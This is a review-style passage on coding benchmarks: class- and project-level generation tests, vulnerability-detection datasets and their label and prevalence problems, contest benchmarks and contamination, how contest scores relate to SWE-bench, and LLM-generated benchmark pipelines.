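*ClassEval-Pro*, a newer benchmark by Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), helps separate the effect of class size from that of missing context. They merged classes from recent GitHub projects into 300 new ones, such as a class that handles both database queries and a game player's inventory. The new classes need only Python's standard library, so no project code is missing. They average 113 lines and about nine methods, compared with 46 lines and five methods in ClassEval.

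Five models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 27.9 to 45.6% on pass@1 when they wrote each class in one go. Long classes are evidently hard even when the model has all the code it needs. These scores aren't comparable with the 84 to 88% on ClassEval, because pass@1 counts a partly correct class as a failure. The best model, the larger of two Qwen3 models, got 84% of individual methods right but only 46% of whole classes.

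Chen and colleagues attribute that difference to trouble coordinating methods within a class. Independent errors in each method could also produce it. If each of nine methods had an independent 84% chance of being right, only about 21% of classes would be entirely correct, less than half the model's actual score. Their review of 500 partly correct classes better supports the coordination explanation. They blamed 38% of the failures on broken links to methods, fields or libraries, although faulty logic was more common at 56%.

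The tests may be a weakness here too. Language models wrote the tests and the reference solutions, and other models judged whether the tests matched the task. GPT-5.1 came last, well behind a Qwen model with only 30 billion parameters. This result is surprising enough to raise doubts about the tests or the settings.

### Whole projects from a design

*RealBench* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) removes the problem of missing project code by having the model write the entire project. It uses 61 Python projects created after late 2024. For each project, the model receives a written description and design diagrams that list the classes, their methods, and the inputs and outputs. People wrote the tests with some help from GPT-4o, and a second person checked them.

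The best of six models, DeepSeek-V3, passed 19.4% of the tests on average. When the models wrote each project in one go, their average score was 25% for projects under 500 lines and 6% for those over 2,000. Size isn't the only factor, since scores were lower for projects of 500 to 1,000 lines than for those of 1,000 to 2,000.

Li and colleagues removed the detailed class diagrams and left only an outline of the packages. This lowered the average score from 16% to about 4% when the models wrote the projects one file at a time. Without the diagrams, the models had to guess the names and inputs that the tests required.

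With the full design, 54% of the errors in RealBench were wrong results and 14% were type errors, a mix closer to ClassEval's than to RealClassEval's. This supports the idea that many of the attribute errors in RealClassEval came from missing information, but doesn't prove it, because RealBench also used different tests and models.

None of these studies gave the same models the same 400 RealClassEval classes with and without the surrounding projects, which would be the most direct test. RepoClassBench suggests that access to the project would narrow the gap considerably. Access probably wouldn't have closed the gap for the models of 2024 and 2025, which still failed many long classes when no project code was missing.

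## Detecting security flaws: artificial and realistic datasets

In the standard test for detecting security flaws, a model reads a single function and labels it vulnerable (an attacker could exploit a flaw in it) or safe. The test compares the model's answer with the dataset's label, so if the label is wrong, a correct answer is marked wrong. Most of the datasets contain C or C++ code, where a small mistake in handling memory can let an attacker crash a program or take it over.

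Since 2020, several teams have found that detectors with excellent scores do badly on more realistic data. Missing project code is one reason, as it probably was when models wrote classes. The other reasons are formulaic test code, test items copied from the training data, wrong labels and an unrealistic share of vulnerable functions.

### Scores when flaws are rare

Accuracy, the share of functions labelled correctly, is a poor measure of a vulnerability detector. If 1 function in 100 is vulnerable, a detector that labels every function safe has 99% accuracy but finds no vulnerabilities. Researchers also report precision, the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable, and recall, the share of vulnerable functions that are flagged. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low.

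Precision depends on how common flaws are. Suppose a detector has 90% recall and wrongly flags 10% of safe functions.

| | 1,000 functions, half vulnerable | 10,000 functions, 1 in 100 vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable functions flagged | 450 of 500 | 90 of 100 |
| Safe functions flagged | 50 of 500 | 990 of 9,900 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 90% | 8% |
| F1 | 90% | 15% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but in the second a programmer has to check 12 alarms to find one real flaw. F1 scores from datasets with different shares of vulnerable functions are therefore not comparable. A rule that flags every function provides a useful baseline. Its F1 is 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of vulnerable functions, which gives 67% on a balanced set and 2% when 1 function in 100 is vulnerable.

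### Textbook flaws

Early neural detectors learned largely from Juliet and SARD, two collections of mostly artificial programs built around known kinds of flaw and originally meant for testing conventional analysis tools. *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) gives a typical example, a function of about ten lines that contains everything needed to spot its mistake. The function moves a pointer along a piece of text in search of a character, then frees the memory at the pointer's new position. The program may crash because C requires the address where the memory block starts.

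They contrast it with a real flaw in pppd, a Linux program that handles network connections. One check was supposed to stop long input from overflowing a fixed-size array, but an earlier condition had already ruled out the values this check looked for, so it could never take effect. Finding the flaw requires working out how the two conditions interact.

The researchers tested four detectors on functions from real projects. Two were recurrent networks, one was a convolutional network and one was a graph network. The researchers built one test set, ReVeal, from security fixes in Chromium and Debian, and 9% of its functions were vulnerable. The other test set came from the video tool FFmpeg and the system emulator QEMU, and 45% of its functions were vulnerable. Without retraining, the detectors' F1 scores were on average 73% lower, in relative terms, than the published ones. After retraining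 on real code, they were still 54% lower. The score of VulDeePecker, one of the recurrent networks, fell from 85.4% to 12.2% on ReVeal, and retraining raised it only to 15.7%.

Flagging every function as vulnerable would get an F1 of about 62% on the FFmpeg and QEMU functions, higher than any of the four retrained detectors, which scored 35 to 57%. On the ReVeal set it would get 17%, higher than two of the four detectors.

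One detector provides a fairly clean test of how much artificial training code matters, because its makers trained it on two datasets. The version trained on Juliet, the artificial set, had a published F1 of 84%, against 57% for the version trained on Draper, a set of functions from real repositories with labels from analysis tools. But on the ReVeal set, the Draper version did better, with 24% against 11%. It also did better on the FFmpeg and QEMU functions.

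Duplicates shared between the training and test data probably inflated the published scores as well. Before training, most of these detectors simplify the code, for example by renaming variables to VAR1, VAR2 and so on, which makes similar functions identical. After this step, 62 to 69% of the samples from Juliet and SARD were duplicates, compared with 9 to 26% in the two real datasets.

### Whole codebases

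A security team normally scans a whole project, where flaws are far rarer than in any of these sets. *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* (Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues, 2024; a different team despite the shared surname) introduced Real-Vul to imitate these conditions. It combines known vulnerable functions from ten projects, including Chromium and Linux, with all the other functions in those projects. The test portion has 1,110 vulnerable functions among more than 900,000, or about 1 in 820. The researchers label the rest "uncertain" instead of safe, since some may have undiscovered flaws.

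LineVul, a transformer-based detector, had a precision of 96% and an F1 of 90% on BigVul, the dataset it was designed for. On Real-Vul its recall was 90%, but it raised 114,629 false alarms, which reduced its precision to 1% and its F1 to 2%.

The published figures imply that LineVul wrongly flagged roughly 1% of safe functions on BigVul and 13% of uncertain functions on Real-Vul. If its error rates had stayed the same as on BigVul, the rarity of flaws in Real-Vul would still have lowered its precision to about 10%. The additional false alarms account for the rest of the drop.

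Some of these figures are doubtful. Real-Vul's vulnerable functions come from BigVul, which was also used to train this version of LineVul. The model had probably seen many of them, so its 90% recall may be too high. Partha Chakraborty and colleagues also report that LineVul scored a random vulnerable function above a random uncertain one only 58% of the time. This is inconsistent with the reported recall and false-alarm rate, which should give at least 78%.

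After retraining on Real-Vul's older code, LineVul reached 99% accuracy but had zero recall, meaning it found none of the vulnerable functions. Training on equal numbers of vulnerable and uncertain functions raised recall to 99% and precision to 11%. Adding dead code (lines that don't affect the program's output) to this balanced training set, so that the detector would rely less on particular words, gave the best result, with 37% precision and 65% recall.

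### Real code, wrong labels

BigVul contains functions from 348 real projects on GitHub, and its labels come from the projects' own security fixes. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is still not a sound benchmark.

The main problem is how BigVul assigns labels. If a security fix changed a function, BigVul labels the old version vulnerable. But programmers often adjust spacing, error messages or calls to the repaired function in the same commit, so functions with only these changes are labelled vulnerable too. A 2023 check by Yizheng Chen and colleagues, cited by Ding and colleagues, found that only 25% of BigVul's "vulnerable" functions really are. Ding and colleagues' own check of the FFmpeg and QEMU set found 24%, although its makers had paid people to pick out the security fixes. This is one of the two "real" sets from the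 2020 study, so some of the poor scores there must reflect bad labels. In the ReVeal set, 15% of the functions labelled vulnerable also appear as safe.

BigVul also has duplicates, with 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in its usual test set being exact copies of training items. The random split causes a subtler leak, because functions changed by the same fix can appear in both the training and test data. A detector may then learn the quirks of a particular fix, including its wrong labels, and be scored as correct for repeating them.

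Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul to avoid these problems. They merged BigVul with three similar datasets and removed duplicate functions, ignoring differences in spacing. They labeled a function vulnerable only if a security fix changed no other function, or if the vulnerability's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database identified it. In samples of 50 functions, 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% from the second were correct. The test set is the newest tenth of the data so that, as in real use, a detector is applied to newer code than it was trained on.

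They then trained five transformer models on each dataset. The table shows their F1 scores.

| Model | Trained and tested on BigVul | Trained on BigVul, tested on PrimeVul | Trained and tested on PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 64.9% | 5.8% | 19.7% |
| CodeBERT | 62.9% | 4.5% | 20.9% |
| UniXcoder | 65.5% | 1.9% | 21.4% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 68.3% | 3.1% | 18.1% |
| CodeGen2.5 7B | 67.3% | 1.9% | 19.6% |

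The collapse in F1 does not show up in accuracy, which rose from about 96% in the first column to 97% in the second because only 2.7% of PrimeVul's test functions are vulnerable. Labelling them all safe would give an accuracy of 97.3%, higher than any of the models achieved. Flagging them all as vulnerable would give an F1 of 5.2%, higher than four of the five F1 scores in the second column.

Retraining on PrimeVul recovered 14 to 19 points, which is roughly how much of the drop came from distribution shift between the two datasets. The remaining gap of more than 40 points is hard to attribute to individual causes, since the labels, duplicates, date order and share of vulnerable functions all changed at once. Exact copies can't explain most of it, because even if a model had identified every copied function from memory, removing them would lower its recall on BigVul by at most 13 points.

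The retrained models would still be of little practical use. Ding and colleagues set each one to flag no more than 0.5% of safe functions, a level they thought developers could tolerate. At that setting, the models missed 89 to 92% of the vulnerable functions.

### Telling a flaw from its fix

PrimeVul also includes a paired test, which removes the effect of vulnerable functions being rare. The model classifies a vulnerable function and, separately, its fixed version, and gets credit only if it labels both correctly. The two versions share at least 80% of their text, so a model can't succeed by learning that, say, functions that handle network data are often vulnerable.

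A model that gives the same answer for both versions in every pair scores zero. Guessing at random gets both answers right in 25% of pairs and both wrong in another 25%. GPT-4, when told to reason step by step, got both right in 12.9% of pairs and both wrong in 8.3%. Ding and colleagues describe this as no better than guessing. That is slightly harsh, because guessing would make the two rates equal, but GPT-4's rates differ by less than 5 points.

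Later results on paired functions show how misleading F1 can be. *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories* (Yildiz, Teo and colleagues, 2025) introduced JitVul, which takes 879 flaws from PrimeVul and attaches the full project to the vulnerable and fixed versions of each function. Given only the function and a basic prompt, GPT-4o had an F1 of 66% but classified both versions correctly in 1% of pairs, so it must have flagged nearly everything as vulnerable.

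More recent models are only slightly better at this. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, gave seven models the same prompt on six sets of pairs. In samples of 200 pairs from each, the models got 7 to 18% right on PrimeVul and 9 to 23% on JitVul. The table shows how four of the models did on the researchers' own set of 1,000 pairs.

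| Model | Right | Flagged both | Cleared both | Backwards | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25% | 53% | 18% | 4% | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 44% | 24% | 11% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18% | 53% | 27% | 2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 82% | 5% | 2% | 67% |

GPT-5.2 ties for the best F1 while getting the fewest pairs right, because it flags almost everything. Across all the models and sets, F1 closely tracked how often a model flagged both versions in a pair (a rank correlation of 0.86) and barely correlated with how often it got pairs right (0.16). The number of correct pairs can also mislead. Qwen3-8B, a small model, gets more pairs right than Opus 4.8, but it also gets far more backwards. After subtracting those, Opus leads by 16 points to 10.

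Wrong labels can't be the main reason for these low scores. For half of the 1,000 pairs, someone had confirmed the flaw by running the code. Even if all of GPT-5.2's correct answers were in that half, the model would have solved only 22% of those pairs.

### When one function isn't enough

A more basic objection is that it may be impossible to tell from a function's code alone whether it is vulnerable. A function that copies text into memory without checking its length is safe only if its callers have already checked it. Ding and colleagues concede that even a human might be unable to judge a function without seeing the rest of the system.

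Wang and Huang (2026), in *Security Is Relative*, found two identical copies of a function in PrimeVul with opposite labels. The function comes from mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. One copy is labeled "safe" because it contains the fix for one flaw, and the other is labeled "vulnerable" because it still contains a second flaw. No detector that sees only the function can get both right. Wang and Huang conclude that security depends on the requirement being checked. A simpler explanation is that "safe" in these datasets means only that programmers had fixed one particular flaw.

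On JitVul, access to the project helped GPT-4o no more than better prompting did. Yildiz and colleagues let models look up a function's callers, the functions it calls and their code. With a basic prompt, this raised GPT-4o's share of correct pairs from 1% to 18%. Without project access, a prompt that included worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning also produced 18%. Combining project access with this prompt gave 19%. GPT-4o evidently had trouble both getting the information and using it.

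The function's text does contain some usable evidence. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six small open models as they processed the code. It ranked the vulnerable version above the fixed one in 78% of pairs of matched length, while the models' written verdicts were close to chance. This doesn't prove that the models had detected the flaws, because the classifier responded to the kind of code that fixes add, such as a new safety check, which is easy to recognise.

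Elaborate systems built around the models have had mixed results. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (Kaniewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) tested five systems that look up similar past flaws and add them to the prompt. With open models, the best system got 22% of PrimeVul pairs right. *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used three model-based agents that reason in different ways and debate their disagreements. This system scored 40% on PrimeVul and 29% on JitVul.

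Wang and Huang report a much higher figure, 64.4% of PrimeVul pairs, but their system solves an easier problem. It first reads the vulnerable and fixed versions of the function, along with the official description of the flaw, and writes a rule that only the fixed version obeys. A model then judges each version against that rule. This could help check whether a known flaw is present, but someone looking for unknown flaws would have no fixed version to start from.

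Agents that can run code can try to trigger a suspected flaw instead of only guessing a label. Benchmarks are also starting to require more than a label. In *VulnGym* (2026), for example, coding agents search a whole repository and report where a flaw is, what causes it and how execution reaches it.

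## Competition problems and what success on them predicts

Programming contests avoid missing code and wrong labels, two of the faults that made the vulnerability datasets unreliable. A contest problem comes with everything needed to solve it, and the organisers check the tests before anyone competes. This makes contest scores fairly easy to interpret as a measure of contest skill, but it is less clear whether they help predict how a model will do in a real project.

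### What a contest problem provides

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) reprints a medium-difficulty Codeforces problem called Backspace. Someone types a string, s, one letter at a time, but may press backspace in place of any letter. Each press deletes the last remaining letter, if there is one. The program must decide whether the result can be a second string, t. For example, replacing the first and fourth letters of "ababa" with backspaces leaves "ba".

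The statement gives the exact input and output formats, four solved cases and a maximum total length of 200,000 letters. The program has two seconds and 256 megabytes of memory. Trying every combination of key presses would take far too long, so a solver needs a shortcut, such as comparing the strings from the end. If the last letters match, both can stay. If they don't, the typist must have pressed backspace instead of typing the last letter of s, which also removes the letter before it, so the program skips two letters of s. The code takes about 25 lines and counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests.

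Ordinary programming work rarely resembles a contest problem. A request may be vague, the new code has to fit existing code, and other people will have to maintain it. *ELABORATION* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists maintainability, readability and collaboration as concerns of other programming tasks that contests leave out. A contest mostly tests whether someone can find an efficient algorithm and code it without mistakes.

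Competition problems usually have strong tests. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that before a contest, a coordinator and at least two expert testers typically try faulty and slow programs on a problem until the tests catch all of them. Benchmarks can't always use these tests, because some contest sites keep them private.

### From APPS to LiveCodeBench Pro

APPS, from 2021, was one of the first large benchmarks of contest problems. Early models solved very few of them, and weak tests made even those results doubtful. Li and colleagues found that in the contest datasets of the time, 30 to 60% of the programs that passed all the tests were wrong. They built CodeContests, a dataset with many extra generated tests, which cut that share to 4%. All of its training problems are older than its test problems.

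AlphaCode solved 34.2% of the CodeContests test problems. For each problem, it generated a large number of programs, discarded those that failed the examples in the statement, grouped the rest and submitted up to ten, so this isn't a pass@1 score. In ten simulated Codeforces contests, its average ranking was in the top 54.3%, close to the middle of the field.

Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) introduced *LiveCodeBench*, a benchmark that keeps adding new contest problems. The version they describe has 511 problems, nearly all from AtCoder and LeetCode. They left out the hardest problems, on which all the models of the time would have scored close to zero. LeetCode doesn't publish its hidden tests, so they had a language model write programs to generate test inputs for its problems.

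LiveCodeBench Pro, from 2025, instead keeps the hard problems and omits LeetCode, which Zheng and colleagues consider too easy and too likely to have leaked. Its 584 problems come from Codeforces, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) for university teams, and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) for school students. It uses the contests' own tests.

### Using dates to find leaked problems

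Jain and colleagues use the publication dates of contest problems to look for contamination. They compare a model's scores on problems published before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. If the developer hasn't disclosed a cutoff, they use the model's release date. A model can't have trained on a problem that didn't exist yet, so a sharp fall in scores at the cutoff suggests that the model had seen some of the older problems.

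DeepSeek-Base 33B, released in the autumn of 2023, had a pass@1 of about 60% on LeetCode problems from May 2023 and about 0% on those from September. The monthly figures are noisy, since the benchmark has only about 18 LeetCode problems per month. Codestral's score fell less, from 36.5% on problems published up to January 2024 to 28.3% on later ones.

A fall in scores could also mean that the later problems were harder. Jain and colleagues checked this by plotting other models' scores over the same months. GPT-4-Turbo and the Claude 3 models, among others, showed no comparable drop, so the problems probably hadn't become much harder. DeepSeek's scores on AtCoder problems also stayed fairly steady, which suggests that LeetCode material in particular had leaked into its training data.

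Results are harder to interpret when every model's score falls. Yang, Liu and colleagues applied the same method to 8,320 problems from Codeforces and AtCoder. GPT-4o scored 50.6% on problems from before its cutoff and 38.7% on later ones, and the other four closed models in their results lost between 7 and 12 points. Contamination may explain these losses, but the later problems may also have been harder. If one model's score had stayed level, that would have been evidence against the second explanation.

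Newer problems also revealed models that were good mainly at HumanEval. Jain and colleagues compared scores on HumanEval+ with scores on LiveCodeBench's easy problems published since September 2023. The correlation was 0.72, but the models formed two groups. Closed models and base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) did about equally well on both. Many open models with further training did well only on HumanEval+. The smallest DeepSeek instruction model, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ and 26.3% on the easy contest problems.

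Jain and colleagues suspect that these models had overfitted to HumanEval, meaning that their training had tuned them to its style of question. The base models' results support this explanation. If the contest problems were simply harder, the base models should show the same gap, but they do not.

### Hard problems in 2025 and 2026

LiveCodeBench Pro sorts problems by their Codeforces rating, an Elo rating like those used in chess. A contestant whose rating equals a problem's rating has a 50% chance of solving it. Problems rated up to 2000 are easy, those from 2000 to 3000 are medium, and those above 3000 are hard. More than 99.9% of contestants fail to solve the hard ones. The table shows some pass@1 results from the first half of 2025.

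| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% | 2116 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | 25.4% | 0% | 1992 |
| o3-mini | 77.5% | 16.9% | 0% | 1777 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.3% | 9.9% | 0% | 1442 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.9% | 0% | 0% | 889 |

A rating of 2116 put o4-mini-high in the top 1.5% of human contestants, although it solved no hard problems. Ten attempts per problem raised the rating of o4-mini at its medium setting from 1793 to 2334, but the model still solved none of the hard ones.

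Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that a large gap remained between models and the best humans soon became outdated. In September 2025, Google DeepMind announced that Gemini had performed at gold-medal level at the ICPC World Finals (cited in *Idea First, Code Later*, Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues, 2026). In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ginsburg (2026) gave two specialised Nemotron models the IOI 2025 problems after the event. The models scored 468 and 502 points, above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3.

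A later version of the larger system attempted the IOI 2026 problems during the event, under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. It scored 535.4 out of 600. The gold threshold was 361.12, and the winner, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026).

Ratings on LiveCodeBench Pro have risen too. Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro* page, which collects published scores, lists GPT-5 at 2176, Gemini 3 Pro at 2439 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2887. Under the standard Elo formula, a contestant with rating R solves a problem rated D with probability

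1 / (1 + 10^((D − R)/400))

For a problem rated 3000, where the hard level begins, this gives a 0.6% chance of solving it at o4-mini-high's rating and a 34% chance at Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The zeros in the 2025 table were therefore close to what the ratings implied, and a model with Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating should solve some hard problems.

The original LiveCodeBench is now nearly saturated. On 1 September, Claude Fable 5.1 led Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench leaderboard* (2026) with 90.52%, and the top seven models were within 2.3 points of one another. Vals AI has since archived the leaderboard.

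Many of the best contest results come from a model combined with a procedure for using it. The smaller of Ginsburg's two models scored 130 points on IOI 2025 before its contest training and 291 after it. A procedure that repeatedly generated, checked and revised solutions raised the score to 468, a slightly larger gain than the training produced. *Evaluating and Improving LLM-based Competitive Program Generation* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect on 80 problems from regional contests in 2024. DeepSeek-R1 solved 5 of them with a basic prompt and 46 after receiving extra information about the problems and several rounds of feedback on its errors.

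### Six models on four benchmarks

Sharifloo and colleagues tested the same six models on exercises, contest problems and tasks that use software libraries. The contest problems were 175 LiveCodeBench problems from January to April 2025. The library tasks were the hard subset of BigCodeBench, which covers jobs such as converting files and forecasting sales.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved by all six models | Solved by none | Best model's pass@1 |
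|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 113 | 1 | 99% |
| MBPP (subset) | 378 | 318 | 2 | 98% |
| LiveCodeBench | 175 | 43 | 35 | 69% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 148 | 14 | 76 | 32% |

The library tasks were harder for these models than the contest problems, even though their reference solutions were about half as long on average. The researchers read the failed answers to identify the causes of failure, sometimes assigning more than one to a task. A flawed or incomplete algorithm contributed to failure on 31 of the 35 unsolved contest problems, and badly formatted output on 10. In one case, the tests required quotation marks around an answer such as 23, and the models left them out.

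Models used flawed algorithms on 35 of the 76 unsolved BigCodeBench tasks, only slightly more than the 32 on which they made formatting mistakes. They also mishandled unusual cases on 27. Many of these failures were partly due to the grading, as with the spreadsheet columns that the prompts didn't name.

The models also ranked differently on the two benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4 did best on LiveCodeBench, where it failed 54 tasks and Llama 3.3 70B failed 100. Llama did best on BigCodeBench-Hard, where it failed 101 tasks and Claude failed 109. Sharifloo and colleagues found that Llama often succeeded by following the prompt literally. When a task asked for a program to go through every address in a network, Claude failed because it skipped two addresses that programmers conventionally leave out. The eight-task difference could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that Llama is better at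 using libraries.

### Finding the idea and writing the code

A failed contest program doesn't show whether the model chose the wrong algorithm or coded the right one badly. Hadhoud and colleagues separated choosing an algorithm from coding it by using editorials, which are contest organisers' explanations of how to solve a problem. They collected 83 problems from seven contests that the major contest sites don't host, so the models are less likely to have seen them in training. Nineteen models wrote a C++ program for each problem from the statement alone, then with an editorial the model had written itself, and then with the organisers' editorial.

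| Pass@1 | Statement alone | With own editorial | With organisers' editorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 models | 23.2% | 23.1% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 68.7% | 83.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 19.3% | 48.2% |
| Average, hardest third of problems | 8.0% | 6.5% | 16.5% |

Having models plan in words first made no difference on average, because a model that can't find the algorithm also can't describe it. Giving models the organisers' explanation helped most of them considerably, and it removed about half of GPT-5's failures.

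On average, though, the models still failed 62% of the problems after reading how to solve them. Hadhoud and colleagues attribute this to trouble with implementation. Some of the failures may come from trouble understanding the editorials, which assume that the reader knows standard contest techniques. A contest medallist who reviewed 22 editorials by GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 found some of them easier to follow than the official ones. The medallist judged 15 of the 22 to be correct. Twelve of those led to working programs, and none of the seven incorrect ones did.

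Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, describe implementation as a strength of the models. They compared 125 failed submissions by o3-mini with 125 by humans of similar rating, and o3-mini's had 34 more errors in the algorithm's logic and 25 fewer in its implementation. The two findings are compatible because their study compared one strong reasoning model with people, while the 62% is an average that includes many weaker models. For the strongest models in 2025, finding the algorithm seems to have been a larger obstacle than implementing it.

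### From contests to repositories

If contest problems measure a general coding ability, models that do well on them should also do well in real projects. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most direct figures on this. It compares ten base models' scores on several benchmarks with the scores their finished versions later got on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked SWE-bench tasks.

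They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n models without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. The formula can also be solved for the typical (root-mean-square) difference in places, shown in the last column. For ten models in random order, this would be about 4.1.

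| Benchmark for the base model | Task | Rank correlation with SWE-bench Verified | Typical difference in places |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Write a short function | −0.39 | 4.8 |
| MBPP | Write a short function | 0.09 | 3.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | Solve a contest problem | 0.46 | 3.0 |
| CRUXEval-O | Predict a program's output | 0.76 | 2.0 |
| RepoBench | Complete code using other files in the project | 0.83 | 1.7 |

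Contest scores predicted the later ranking slightly better than short exercises did. With only ten models, the true correlation for LiveCodeBench could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.8. The two strongest correlations are less likely to be due to chance.

Yu and colleagues suggest that MBPP predicts poorly because its scores are bunched between 67 and 86%. This can't be the whole explanation, since RepoBench scores lie in an even narrower range, from 73 to 83%, and predict best. A more likely reason is that RepoBench's tasks resemble the work more closely. The comparison is also limited because different companies trained the finished models in different ways, which would weaken any link between a base model's score and the final result.

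The main evidence for a shared ability comes from comparing a wide range of models. Jain and colleagues found correlations above 0.88 between all four tasks in LiveCodeBench: writing programs, repairing them, predicting their output and working out the correct answer for a test. But all four use contest problems, so these correlations provide little evidence about how well models work in repositories. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) argue against relying on a few benchmarks but concede that clearly stronger models tend to lead on most tasks.

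Their experiment supports the view that resolving repository issues and solving competition problems are separate skills. They compared each of seven publicly available models with the model it was built from. Other teams had trained the seven on records of agents resolving issues in repositories. SWE-bench Verified scores rose by 13 to 33 points, but scores on 341 recent LiveCodeBench problems changed by between −8.5 and +2.1 points. The table shows two of the pairs.

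| Model | SWE-bench Verified | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.0% | 28.2% |
| The same model after issue training (SWE-agent-LM-32B) | 40.2% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.0% | 61.0% |
| The same model after issue training (DeepSWE-Preview) | 42.2% | 60.1% |

The two trained models score almost the same on repository issues, but one solves more than twice as many contest problems as the other. The SWE-bench scores come from the original developers, who may have used different agent scaffolds (the software that lets a model read files, run commands and edit code), so small differences between those scores mean little. The 35-point gap on LiveCodeBench is too large to dismiss for that reason.

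The issue training probably taught models how to work as agents, among other things. Yu and colleagues ran six base models on SWE-bench Verified, and five solved nothing because they couldn't operate the tools reliably. One of the five was the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose finished version scores 80.6%. A model that codes well can therefore score low on repository tasks because it hasn't learned to work as an agent.

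Shibaev and colleagues also tested the models without tools, on code from Django, the web framework that supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In one test, a model received an error report and a file with one broken method, and had to return a corrected method. Six of the seven issue-trained models did worse than the models they were built from, although some of the largest drops came from answers that ignored the instructions. Even bug-fixing skill didn't carry over reliably from one format to another in the same project.

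Repository work may not be a single skill either. *EDIT-Bench* (2025) uses real requests from programmers to change their code. Across 17 models, its scores had a correlation of only 0.32 with SWE-bench scores, too weak to rule out chance. *BenchScope* (2026) reports that SWE-bench tasks are much more alike than BigCodeBench tasks, in that models tend to pass or fail them together. It attributes this to the routine that nearly every SWE-bench task follows, which is to read a bug report, find the code, edit it and run the tests. A model that has learned this routine can score well on SWE-bench without being equally good at other work in the same repository.

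## Problems, tests and bugs made by language models

Researchers cannot control when new contest problems and GitHub issues appear, and these can leak into training data soon afterwards. A language model can write new test items on demand, in large numbers and at little cost. Making ClassEval's 100 classes by hand took about 500 hours, while *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) planted 50,000 bugs in real projects with about 20 hours of labour and $1,360.

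However, the model that generates the test data may produce mostly problems it can already solve, write faulty tests, or give itself and related models an advantage.

### One pipeline, step by step

*InfoSynth* (Garg, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical pipeline, in which GPT-4o makes new Python problems from existing ones, called seeds, taken from MBPP or LeetCode. GPT-4o either writes an easier, a similar and a harder version of one seed, or combines two seeds. For example, it turned a problem about summing an array into a harder one in which the array may contain lists nested to any depth.

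GPT-4o then writes a solution and a set of tests. The pipeline runs the solution against the tests and returns the results to GPT-4o, which revises its work until every test passes or it runs out of attempts. The pipeline removes problems whose solutions still fail, as well as near-duplicates. Finally, GPT-4o rewrites each question to mention details that the tests depend on, such as what to return for an empty list. This raised most models' scores by 5 to 15%, so unclear questions had caused some of the failures.

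The same model wrote the solutions and the tests, so a solution could pass even if both were based on the same wrong interpretation of the question. Garg and colleagues manually checked 100 problems from each of their six datasets and found 96 to 98% fully correct.

### What the filter keeps

The execution filter favours problems that GPT-4o can already solve. When GPT-4o wrote a mix of easier and harder variants of MBPP problems, 539 of 1,002 survived. When it wrote only harder variants, 219 of 1,007 did. With LeetCode seeds, the number was 163 of 997. (A caption in the paper describes these as the problems removed, but the published scores are fractions of these numbers, so they must be the problems kept.)

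Garg and colleagues note that the datasets with the most rejections were the hardest, and suggest that filtering helps make a benchmark more challenging. A simpler explanation is that hard material causes both the rejections and the low scores. Garg and colleagues also found that filtering made the problems less novel, probably because GPT-4o had more trouble solving unfamiliar ones. AutoCodeBench, a 2025 benchmark written by models in many programming languages, instead filters out easy problems, dropping any that a test model solves in all ten attempts.

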